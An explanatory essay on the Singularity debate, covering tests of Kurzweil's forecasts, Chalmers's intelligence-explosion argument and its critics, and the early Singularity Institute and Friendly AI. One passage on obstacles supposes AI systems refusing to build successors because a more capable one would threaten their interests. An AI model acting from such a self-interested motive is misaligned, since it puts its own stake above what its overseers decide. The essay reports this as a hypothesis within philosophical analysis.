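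Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, arranged a more independent test. He split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each worked through them in a random order and made 531 assessments in total, on a five-point scale from true to false. Because Kurzweil had made his forecasts by decade, a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of the second test. The rows do not add up to exactly 100 per cent because of rounding.

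| Forecasts for | True | Weakly true | Cannot decide | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 27% | 15% | 11% | 14% | 32% |
| 2019 | 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 52% |

A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that they rated 30 per cent at least weakly true and 57 per cent at least weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own accuracy.

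Much of the gap comes from how generously each side reads the forecasts. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also said most portable computers would have no keyboard, which is true if cameras and music players count as portable computers. When critics pointed out that displays projecting images onto the eye were rare, he replied that he had only said they would exist. Some of these readings are fair, but someone using the forecasts in 1999 to plan for 2009 would not have read them that way.

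Kurzweil's score also depends on timing and on how his forecasts are counted. He gives himself credit for some technologies that were still a few years away, arguing that he was forecasting decades. Dividing the text differently changes the score, because several statements may depend on one development. If virtual reality fails to catch on, an assessor can count one wrong forecast or half a dozen. Assessors unanimously judged five of the 2019 statements false, and all five required convincing virtual presence or touch.

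A score of 42 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Kurzweil was often specific, and most people in 1999 would probably have done worse. He predicted that in 2019 people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, and assessors rated this statement among his most accurate for that year. But some of his predictions were easy. The same statement included the prediction that privacy would remain a political issue, and the statement rated most accurate of all was that an underclass would still exist.

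Judging by his record, Kurzweil expects new technology to spread faster than it does. If his forecasts come true about ten years late, the one for 2029 will come true in about 2039. If the world changes half as fast as he expected in 1999, that thirty-year forecast will take sixty years and come true in 2059.

### Does progress require understanding the brain?

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 because researchers would not know how to write the software, even with faster hardware. AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed in time.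 They expected a "complexity brake" to slow the first, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so understanding does not accelerate as computing does.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. One of those arguments is that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome contains it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes his estimate that the compressed genome takes up only about 50 million bytes, less than many computer programs. He argues that the brain's vast number of connections comes from repeating a modest set of instructions.

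This does limit how much design information evolution could have put there. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand if its effects depend on how cells grow and interact, and on years of experience afterwards. Biologists finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but the map does not by itself explain how the fly thinks. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has around 86 billion. Allen and Greaves were right about this part. Nobody is close to reverse engineering the human brain, or to building the blood-cell-sized robots that Kurzweil expected to scan it from inside by 2030.

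Paul Allen and Mark Greaves were much less right about building AI from scratch. Their "complexity brake" slows progress only where progress depends on understanding, and large language models owe little to brain scans and are not fully understood even by their makers. Kurzweil had called the brain's blueprint the most compelling source of software, but in the same essay he also described engineers training massively parallel neural networks to read and then absorb the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s. His date was a few years early, but his description was very close to what happened.

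### Can he choose the milestones?

Kurzweil also supports the law with charts of major events in the history of life and technology. The gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades, so change appears to be accelerating. Theodore Modis, a physicist and technology forecaster who had compiled much of the data, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil's treatment lacked scientific rigour and mistook the early part of an S-curve for endless exponential growth.

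The choice of events is a serious problem, because people remember recent history in more detail and so tend to list turning points closer together near the present. A list of events from 1,000 years ago, 100 years ago, 10 years ago and last year has gaps of 900, 90 and 9 years. Somebody making such a list in 1500 could have found a singularity due around 1500. Counting different things can even reverse the trend. Scientific American's critic notes that the physicist Jonathan Huebner found that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

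Kurzweil replied in his book that fifteen lists by different compilers showed the same acceleration. The pattern therefore can't come from his own choice of events, but all fifteen compilers lived in the present and shared its perspective. In his answer to Kelly, he conceded that these charts show only that change has accelerated in the past, and that extending them into the future is "utterly invalid". The forecasts then rest on the price of computing, which a compiler's memory cannot distort in the same way.

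Modis later tried a test that avoids this problem. In 2021 he wrote that the exponential trend implied about five milestones comparable to the transistor or nuclear energy in the previous twenty years, and that he could find none. Many people would now count large language models as one, which is still fewer than five but shows how much the result depends on when someone counts.

### Looking for the Singularity in the economy

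Nordhaus looked at economic statistics instead of milestones. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, he asked what those statistics should show if rapid progress in computing were about to sharply speed up growth across the whole economy. The answer depends on how easily computing can replace everything else. Suppose computing makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows at 50 per cent a year, while the rest grows at 1 per cent. The whole economy then grows by about 3.5 per cent. If computing's share rises to half, growth reaches 25.5 per cent. But if computing gets cheaper and people spend the same share of their money on it, its speed makes little difference to total growth, because the slow sectors limit it.

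So Nordhaus looked for signs that this share was rising. He also looked for faster productivity growth and a rising share of national income going to the owners of capital, which would suggest that machines were replacing labour. Most of his tests were negative. Productivity growth had not sped up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that extending the trends put a singularity around 2100 or later.

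Kurzweil has long argued that economic statistics miss most of the benefit of cheaper computing, because a $1,000 computer counts as $1,000 however powerful it is. He is partly right, especially about free services, but official statisticians do adjust computer prices for quality, and an explosion on the scale he predicts would be hard to miss. A stronger defence is that the tests use data from a period when people still did the research. If machines take over research, growth could change quickly without decades of warning in the data. On this argument, the tests do not count against his forecast, but past economic trends do not support it either.

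### The forecast today

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and still stood by them in 2025. The New Republic's *The Prophet* points out that human-level machines have always been a "mile marker" for him on the way to a merger of human and machine intelligence. The merger depends on tiny devices that link brains to computers, which are further from existing technology than human-level AI is.

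In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules, each of three judges interviews a computer and three people, spending two hours with each, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes. Fooling a determined expert for two hours is much harder, but Kurzweil still has a good chance of winning.

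Winning the bet would not show that a machine can do everything a person can. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and most expected that to take much longer. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and an even chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every task. A year earlier, the even-chance date was 2060. The 2023 survey also asked about automating every occupation, and the even-chance date for that was 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Answers that depend this much on wording are weak evidence for any particular year, and forecasts made since then range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century.

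Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked eccentric in 1999 and is now at the early end of what informed people expect. It is plausible for work done at a computer, but three years looks too short for AI to match everything any human can do, such as nursing a patient or rewiring an old house.

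## What is David Chalmers's argument, and where could it fail?

Vinge and Kurzweil dated the Singularity by extending hardware trends. Chalmers thought such trends a poor guide, because the main difficulty in AI was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In his 2010 paper, which grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he asked instead whether superintelligence follows from premises that are hard to deny. He used three:

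1. Equivalence: before long, people will build AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Extension: soon after AI exists, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than anybody.
3. Amplification: soon after AI+ exists, there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

Chalmers cautiously takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he concludes only that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. He personally thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, by about 2040.

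Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a worldwide ban would be a defeater. If people cannot build a human-level machine at all, that inability is not a defeater, and the equivalence premise is false. Chalmers has to exclude inability because otherwise he would be claiming only that the Singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

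### Building a machine as intelligent as a person

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that people will be able to emulate a brain. The brain is a machine, in that its parts behave and interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and a simulation that behaves like a person counts as AI.

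Critics have attacked each step. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle holds that a perfect emulation might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that produced superintelligent work would change the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that a non-physical mind steers the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one.

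Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom raised a difficulty in their commentary on the paper. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, that planet's inhabitants would look back on a history in which evolution had succeeded, just as we do, so our own existence is weak evidence that the task is easy. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers accepted that this worry, together with concerns about evolution's complexity, left the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

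The argument therefore depends mainly on emulation, which could be slow. In the same reply, Chalmers was deliberately generous with time, allowing until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells well, another century for any remaining structure that matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings. But he also gave better than even odds of human-level AI by 2100, so he must have been counting partly on other routes. He doubted that programmers could write such a mind directly, but he did not rule out machine learning.

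### Going past the human level

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not lead to more intelligent children.

Emulation has the same weakness, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. The method that best supports the equivalence premise therefore gives little support to the extension premise. Chalmers answers that emulated people, running on fast hardware or in large numbers, could help find an extendible method. This is plausible, but it adds a step that might take a long time.

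Machine learning avoids the problem, since its users can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI developers have taken this route, and their systems have improved with more data and computing power, so the extension premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the highest level possible, or the highest that humans can create, though a sceptic could still argue for either. Chess programs kept improving after they overtook the world champion in the late 1990s.

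### How far a 10 per cent gain can go

To support the amplification premise, Chalmers makes Good's argument more precise. He supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer by some ratio δ, such as 1.1, and that it and each later machine can design a successor more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio. Eventually, one of these machines would be far enough above human intelligence to count as AI++.

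Everything depends on that supposition, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If one machine beats another by 10 per cent in intelligence, the thesis implies that the best machine it can design beats the other's best design by at least 10 per cent too. Chalmers suggests treating a hundredfold gain as enough for superintelligence. At a steady 10 per cent, this takes 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. The result changes drastically if the gains shrink:

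| Gain in each generation | Total after 10 generations | Total after 49 generations | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times the start | 107 times | No limit |
| 10% at first, then each gain 95% as large as the last | 2.2 times | 6 times | 7 times |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (each gain half the last) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

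In the third row the total never levels off, but a hundredfold gain would take about 60 billion billion generations. The first two rows matter more in practice, because they are still fairly close after ten generations even though one leads to superintelligence and the other stops at seven times the starting level. Someone watching the early stages of an intelligence explosion might not be able to tell which of the two it was following.

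The generations also have to be short. If "soon after" means thirty years, each of the 49 can last only about seven months. Chalmers expects machines from AI+ onwards to work faster than people because they will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Manufacturing delays would limit this gain, as they limit the speed explosion.

Chalmers himself points out another difficulty, the choice of scale. Suppose a machine scores 100 and its successors score 110 and 121. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, those scores become 2, 2.04 and 2.08, and a hundredfold gain is only a rise from 2 to 4. The steady 10 per cent gain becomes a shrinking percentage, even though the machines are the same. Chalmers says the scale must fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. However, IQ tests only rank people against each other, and few people have a clear intuition about what "10 per cent more intelligent" means.

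Chalmers offers little direct support for the thesis. He notes that Turing's work led to the computer, although Turing was, he suggests, only somewhat better than the average person at designing things. He also repeats a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching would also be better at training teachers. The superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, presumably because pupils' brains limit what even the best teaching can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make Good's conclusion believable. Machines may differ from pupils because a designer can replace the whole brain, but we still don't know how much better the next one will be.

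### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any scale people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a scale would at least measure something people care about. He also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It uses a capacity G, which helps a system create systems with more G, and a capacity H, which is whatever we care about. G might be programming ability and H the ability to reason about science.

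Write G(a) for the amount of G that system *a* has, always a positive number, and H(a) for its amount of H. Chalmers defines two ways in which one capacity can track another:

- G strictly tracks H if more G always brings at least proportionately more H. Whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G loosely tracks H if enough G guarantees any level of H. For every level *y* there is a level *x* such that any system with G above *x* has H above *y*.

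He then defines G′(a) as the highest level of G that *a* can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if we can create systems with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in those systems and their descendants. The second condition is the proportionality thesis applied to one specific capacity.

To derive the explosion, suppose people build the best system they can, and it has δ times as much G as they do. Because G strictly tracks G′, that system can build one with at least δ² times as much G as people have, and after *n* generations the figure is at least δⁿ. If G loosely tracks H, then H will eventually pass any level too. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold gain in G again takes 49 generations. If H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold, that gain in H takes 73 generations.

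This version is more precise, and it shows that loose tracking guarantees only that H will get very high, not that it will do so quickly. Suppose H goes up by one point each time G goes up tenfold. G still loosely tracks H, because H has no ceiling. But if G grows by 10 per cent a generation, it takes about 24 generations to rise tenfold, so programming ability would explode while scientific reasoning gained one point every 24 generations.

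Whether G tracks a given H is a factual question. Chalmers finds it more plausible that G tracks scientific ability than that it tracks happiness. He adds that G need only track the ability to *create* systems with H. A brilliant but miserable designer might still know how to build a happy machine, though it would also need the motivation to do so.

### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into three kinds. A structural obstacle means no interesting capacity amplifies itself. A correlation obstacle means some capacity does amplify itself, but few other interesting capacities grow with it. A manifestation obstacle means people or machines could produce an explosion but do not, because of a defeater.

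Structural obstacles include a ceiling on intelligence just above our own, which Chalmers thinks unlikely because evolution would have to have reached it only recently. People might also be just short of being able to design something better than themselves, but his arguments for the first two premises are meant to rule that out. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. A designer who makes only small improvements may get stuck with a design that no small change can improve, as a climber who only walks uphill may end up on a minor peak. Chalmers replies that designers can also switch to a very different design, as aircraft engineers did when they moved from propellers to jets. The reply is reasonable, but someone has to think of the new design first, and nobody knows how different it would need to be.

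Chalmers thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious kind, and motivation the most likely of these, though he never gives a probability. He reaches this view partly by playing down the alternatives. He cannot rule out a disaster such as a global war. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or materials, but he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which might then find more.

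People or machines could choose to stop progress at any stage. People may lose their enthusiasm as the singularity approaches, or governments may forbid the work. The machines may decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they worry, as people do, that a more capable successor would threaten their interests.

When Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether governments might prevent the development of advanced AI, they agreed that the United States would not try, because a foreign power might then develop it first. Such competition, which Vinge also described, makes a lasting ban less likely. A single AI+ with a strong goal of creating successors might also be enough to keep the process going, if it came first. If other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to stop it.

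### What the commentators said

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. In his reply, Chalmers sorted all but one by their position on whether a singularity is likely. Four supported the idea, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were sceptical outright. He did not place the commentary by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was mainly about consciousness.

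The count is a poor guide to informed opinion, because several contributors, including Kurzweil, were already known for their views on the subject. Some supporters also lacked good reasons. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics require a singularity, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that his own designs for self-improving programs had nearly reached one. Neither argument persuaded Chalmers. Only three of the seven outright sceptics dealt with his premises in detail.

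Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, since each machine has to beat its maker by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but McDermott can still deny that machines will keep improving by that amount, and Chalmers admits that he has no decisive argument that they will.

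McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers has the better argument here, because he needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+ and expects later machines to invent new methods.

Chalmers then argued that McDermott's position still leaves room for something close to a singularity. Even if intelligence stopped just above the human level, machines could be much faster and more numerous than people. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which would mean working about 160 million times as fast. The example rather undermines the point, though, because much of the project's time went into building and running enormous plants to separate uranium and make plutonium, and fast thinking could not do that in a second. A research problem that needs only thought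 would be a better example.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Ordinary computers all belong to one class, because given enough time and memory each can compute whatever the others can. Bringsjord claimed that a machine in this class can never create one in a higher class. He also held that human minds belong to the higher class, so AI could not even match them.

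Chalmers's best reply is that a difference in intelligence need not be a difference in class. If human minds work by computation, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and that class may also include far more intelligent minds. If human minds do belong to a higher class, then some natural process puts them there, and engineers might use that process too. Bringsjord would need to show both that superintelligence requires the higher class and that no artificial system can reach it, and he shows neither.

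Hanson made the unusual complaint that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture was developing too, so he argued that human intelligence would reach the level of AI++ without any machines. Chalmers answered that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, which might produce people more intelligent than anybody alive today, but not people as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Scores have since stopped rising, or have fallen, in several rich countries, which makes Hanson's route look even slower.

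The philosopher Jesse Prinz started from Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. If superintelligences are likely to exist, they have probably run many simulated worlds, and we are probably in one. Our creators would then have reason to destroy us before we built something that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that superintelligences would probably run millions of simulations unattended and collect statistics at the end, and would have safeguards against anything escaping.

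Prinz added that we may destroy ourselves anyway, through disease, weapons or damage to the environment. Chalmers accepted this because he claims only that superintelligence will arrive if there are no defeaters. His answer is consistent, but it means that if a defeater were almost certain, every step of his argument could be sound and the Singularity would still almost certainly never happen.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might depend largely on it.

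### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed that thesis ten years later in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

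He begins by arguing that sustained growth at such rates is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need a great deal of evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. This is fair, but some defenders make a more extraordinary claim than others. Many writers expect the growth rate itself to keep rising. Chalmers needs growth of about 17 per cent a year, if a hundredfold gain within thirty years is enough for him. The price of computing has fallen faster than that for decades, although nobody has shown that intelligence can grow in the same way.

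Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so machine researchers would face it too. Even a slight decline adds up over many generations, as the second row of the table shows.

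He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. Better designers might find a way around the slow part, but mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build.

His fourth reason is physical limits. Some parts of the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them. But these are limits on today's chips, not on intelligence as such. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level intelligence on very little power.

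His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the most advanced chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but hardly anyone would say that the intelligence of computers had grown as much.

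The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because chess and Go use Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad's objection therefore has the same problem Chalmers raised about his own argument, that growth can look proportional on one scale and not on another. The findings on weather and protein folding do not depend on Elo ratings.

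Thorstad's objections to Chalmers's own evidence are more persuasive. Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and the dispute is about what happens dozens of generations later. Chalmers also moves from Turing's skill as a designer to the intelligence of what he designed. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. The early computers could not design anything, so the case does not show design ability passing from one generation to the next.

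Thorstad criticises Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on similar grounds. Bostrom calculates a machine's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort applied to it by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in step with the machine's intelligence and difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and he supports this with the steady improvement of hardware under roughly constant effort. Thorstad is clearly right that this effort was not constant, since it rose eighteenfold.

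However, the same figure is less damaging to the idea of an explosion than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled in power about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, each doubling could provide up to twice as many of them. Research effort would then grow faster than the difficulty of the research, and progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. This would not happen if copies of a program added little to each other's work, or if the research had to wait for factories and experiments. Research on AI software may also have quite different returns from research on chips.

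### Replies, and Chalmers's view in 2026

In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discuss the value of copies while answering Thorstad and other critics. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also offer evidence and a mathematical model for strong growth.

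A reader of their draft on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the assumption that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research, arguing that identical copies would share the same blind spots and that science needs people who disagree. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of one talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a firm that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates.

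Both have a point, but the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require copies to be as good as new colleagues. On the chip figures, doubling the number of researchers would have to yield only about 14 per cent more useful work to keep up with the rising difficulty. Even copies with a narrow range of ideas might manage that, as long as nothing else held them up.

Another response, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes more to the critics. According to its abstract, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

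Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his working paper but "undersupported" in the journal version (Thorstad 2024). The weaker claim is easier to defend, because an assumption can lack support and still be true, and it fits his evidence better.

Chalmers said in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Why Is This Happening?*, that as a student he had thought human-level AI might be a hundred years away, and that progress over the past fifteen years had been much faster than he and many others expected. He now considers AI systems at least as good as an average person at mathematics, programming, writing and even philosophy, though perhaps not yet as good as the very best. Asked where this was heading, he answered "definitely yes" to whether they would eventually match or surpass the best humans at many such things.

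Chalmers gave no new date or odds, but his 2010 definition requires AI only to be as intelligent as an average person. By his own description, machines have come close to that about fourteen years before the end of the period in which he would have been surprised to see it. This makes the equivalence premise much easier to accept. It is only weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, because human researchers did most of the work behind this progress.

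## Why was the Singularity Institute founded, and what did it mean by Friendly AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky started an organisation to bring about an intelligence explosion ten years before Chalmers's paper on whether one would happen. Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer on AI who had argued for the Singularity on mailing lists since his teens. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, when he was 20, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The Atkinses provided the first money. An old copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), describes them as internet entrepreneurs.

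### A plan to finish by 2010

Yudkowsky had published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the still hypothetical manufacture of machines atom by atom, could produce weapons able to wipe out all life on Earth. He thought a superhuman AI might prevent that, so he set a deadline of 2010 for building one, and preferably 2005. He defined success as at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

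He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, and then do so again with the intelligence it has gained. He thought this was too much work for any one project, so he looked for a way to get the software industry to do most of it:

1. Volunteers write Flare, a new programming language. Flare stores programs and data as XML, a format that labels each piece of text, so that other programs can easily attach notes to any part.
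2. Volunteers also write Aicore, a free AI framework with a separate module for each subject. A module lets the AI represent things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand their purposes and invent new ones.
3. The most important early modules deal with computer code. Companies adopt Aicore because it makes software cheaper, and a whole industry starts improving it.
4. Aicore comes to understand code so well that it can rewrite any program to run faster, including itself.
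5. A research team turns the best version into a seed AI and runs it on a supercomputer.

The plan is weakest between its last two steps. A program that speeds up its own code gains no new abilities, and it soon runs out of things to speed up. Yudkowsky himself expected the result to be a superbly optimised design that still could not do scientific research. He wrote that going further needed "a fundamental spark of creativity", but the plan does not explain where that would come from. He was right that computer code would suit AI well, although today's systems learned to program from enormous amounts of human writing, not from hand-built modules.

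Another document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", described the design of the seed AI. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, announced a half-finished version to a mailing list, with "Applied Theology 101" among its alternative titles. He rewrote it in 2000 and came to believe that a seed AI might need far fewer resources. By September he had marked much of the Plan as obsolete. The institute would now rely on a private research team rather than on open-source volunteers or a new industry. It kept Flare and put the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge of it in July 2001, but cancelled the project in 2003.

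The Plan also advises on dealing with governments that try to restrict AI. Yudkowsky suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries, being ready to move the project to Australia or China, and possibly continuing it anonymously underground. The Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI, now wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

### When did the purpose change?

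MIRI says that its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. Some reference works date the change to 2005. The institute's tax returns seem to contradict both accounts, because they list its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" for every year from 2000 to 2006.

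The tax returns are weak evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000, because an American charity completes its return after the end of the year it covers.

On 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that two years earlier he had thought an AI needed no initial goals, that he now wanted to give it some, and that he would have to write a web page "specifically about Friendly AI". He later described his original view as a huge blunder about how morality works. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalls making this mistake at sixteen and not acknowledging a problem until he was twenty. He turned 21 on 11 September 2000, so if his memory is right, he began to change his mind no more than about six weeks after the founding, and perhaps before it.

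However, the institute took up safety while still aiming to bring about the Singularity. In April 2001, Yudkowsky's announcement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* listed Friendly AI among the institute's subjects but gave its long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly. In 2004 he was still planning to build the AI himself. So 2005 is too late a date for the start of the institute's concern with safety, and MIRI's dates are about right. The later date may reflect the talks on AI as an existential risk that the institute gave that year, after moving from Atlanta to California.

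### Why intelligence alone would not be enough

Yudkowsky's earlier position followed from an argument about the meaning of life. If some things are objectively worth doing, a superintelligence would discover them more reliably than people could. If nothing is, no outcome is worse than any other, even one in which the AI kills everybody. Either way, there seemed to be nothing to lose by building the AI and letting it find out what, if anything, is worth doing. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) contrasted an AI designed on these lines with one that starts with a fixed goal of maximising joy.

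The argument goes wrong in the second case. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that objective values exist, and that the AI would then achieve something worth 100. If every outcome in the other case counts as zero, building the AI has an expected value of 10. But people would still care about their lives and families if no objective truth told them to. If the AI would destroy all of that, and we count the loss as 100, the expected value becomes

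(0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × 100) = −80

In September 2000 Yudkowsky corrected this part by proposing default goals that the AI would follow if it found no objective meaning of life. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of his later essay on the period, Friendly AI began as such a contingency plan and let him reconsider his views gradually. In that essay's sequel, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (September 2008), he criticises his 2001 self for finding new justifications for the same plan instead of admitting that he had been wrong.

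He still assumed that an AI which discovered moral truths would act on them. He gave this up when he began to think of a superintelligence as an "optimisation process", meaning anything that steers the world towards outcomes that score highly on some measure. Natural selection is an example. It is very good at producing animals that leave many descendants, including wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Getting better at steering does not change the measure, so a chess program that becomes stronger still selects moves only by whether they help it win.

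A more intelligent machine would know more about morality than a chess program does. Yudkowsky had already dealt with a related point in his September 2000 message. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, had argued that an AI that modelled people well enough to settle their disputes would take on some of their troublesome traits. He replied that people have to sympathise with each other to understand each other, whereas an AI could simulate an emotion without having it. He meant this to be reassuring, but it also implies that an AI could understand compassion perfectly without being compassionate.

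Some philosophers, especially followers of Immanuel Kant, would disagree, because they think any fully rational being has to act morally. If they are right, enough intelligence might make a machine good. But moral truths would have to exist and also motivate every mind that understood them, whatever it wanted beforehand. Building a superintelligence on that assumption would be reckless.

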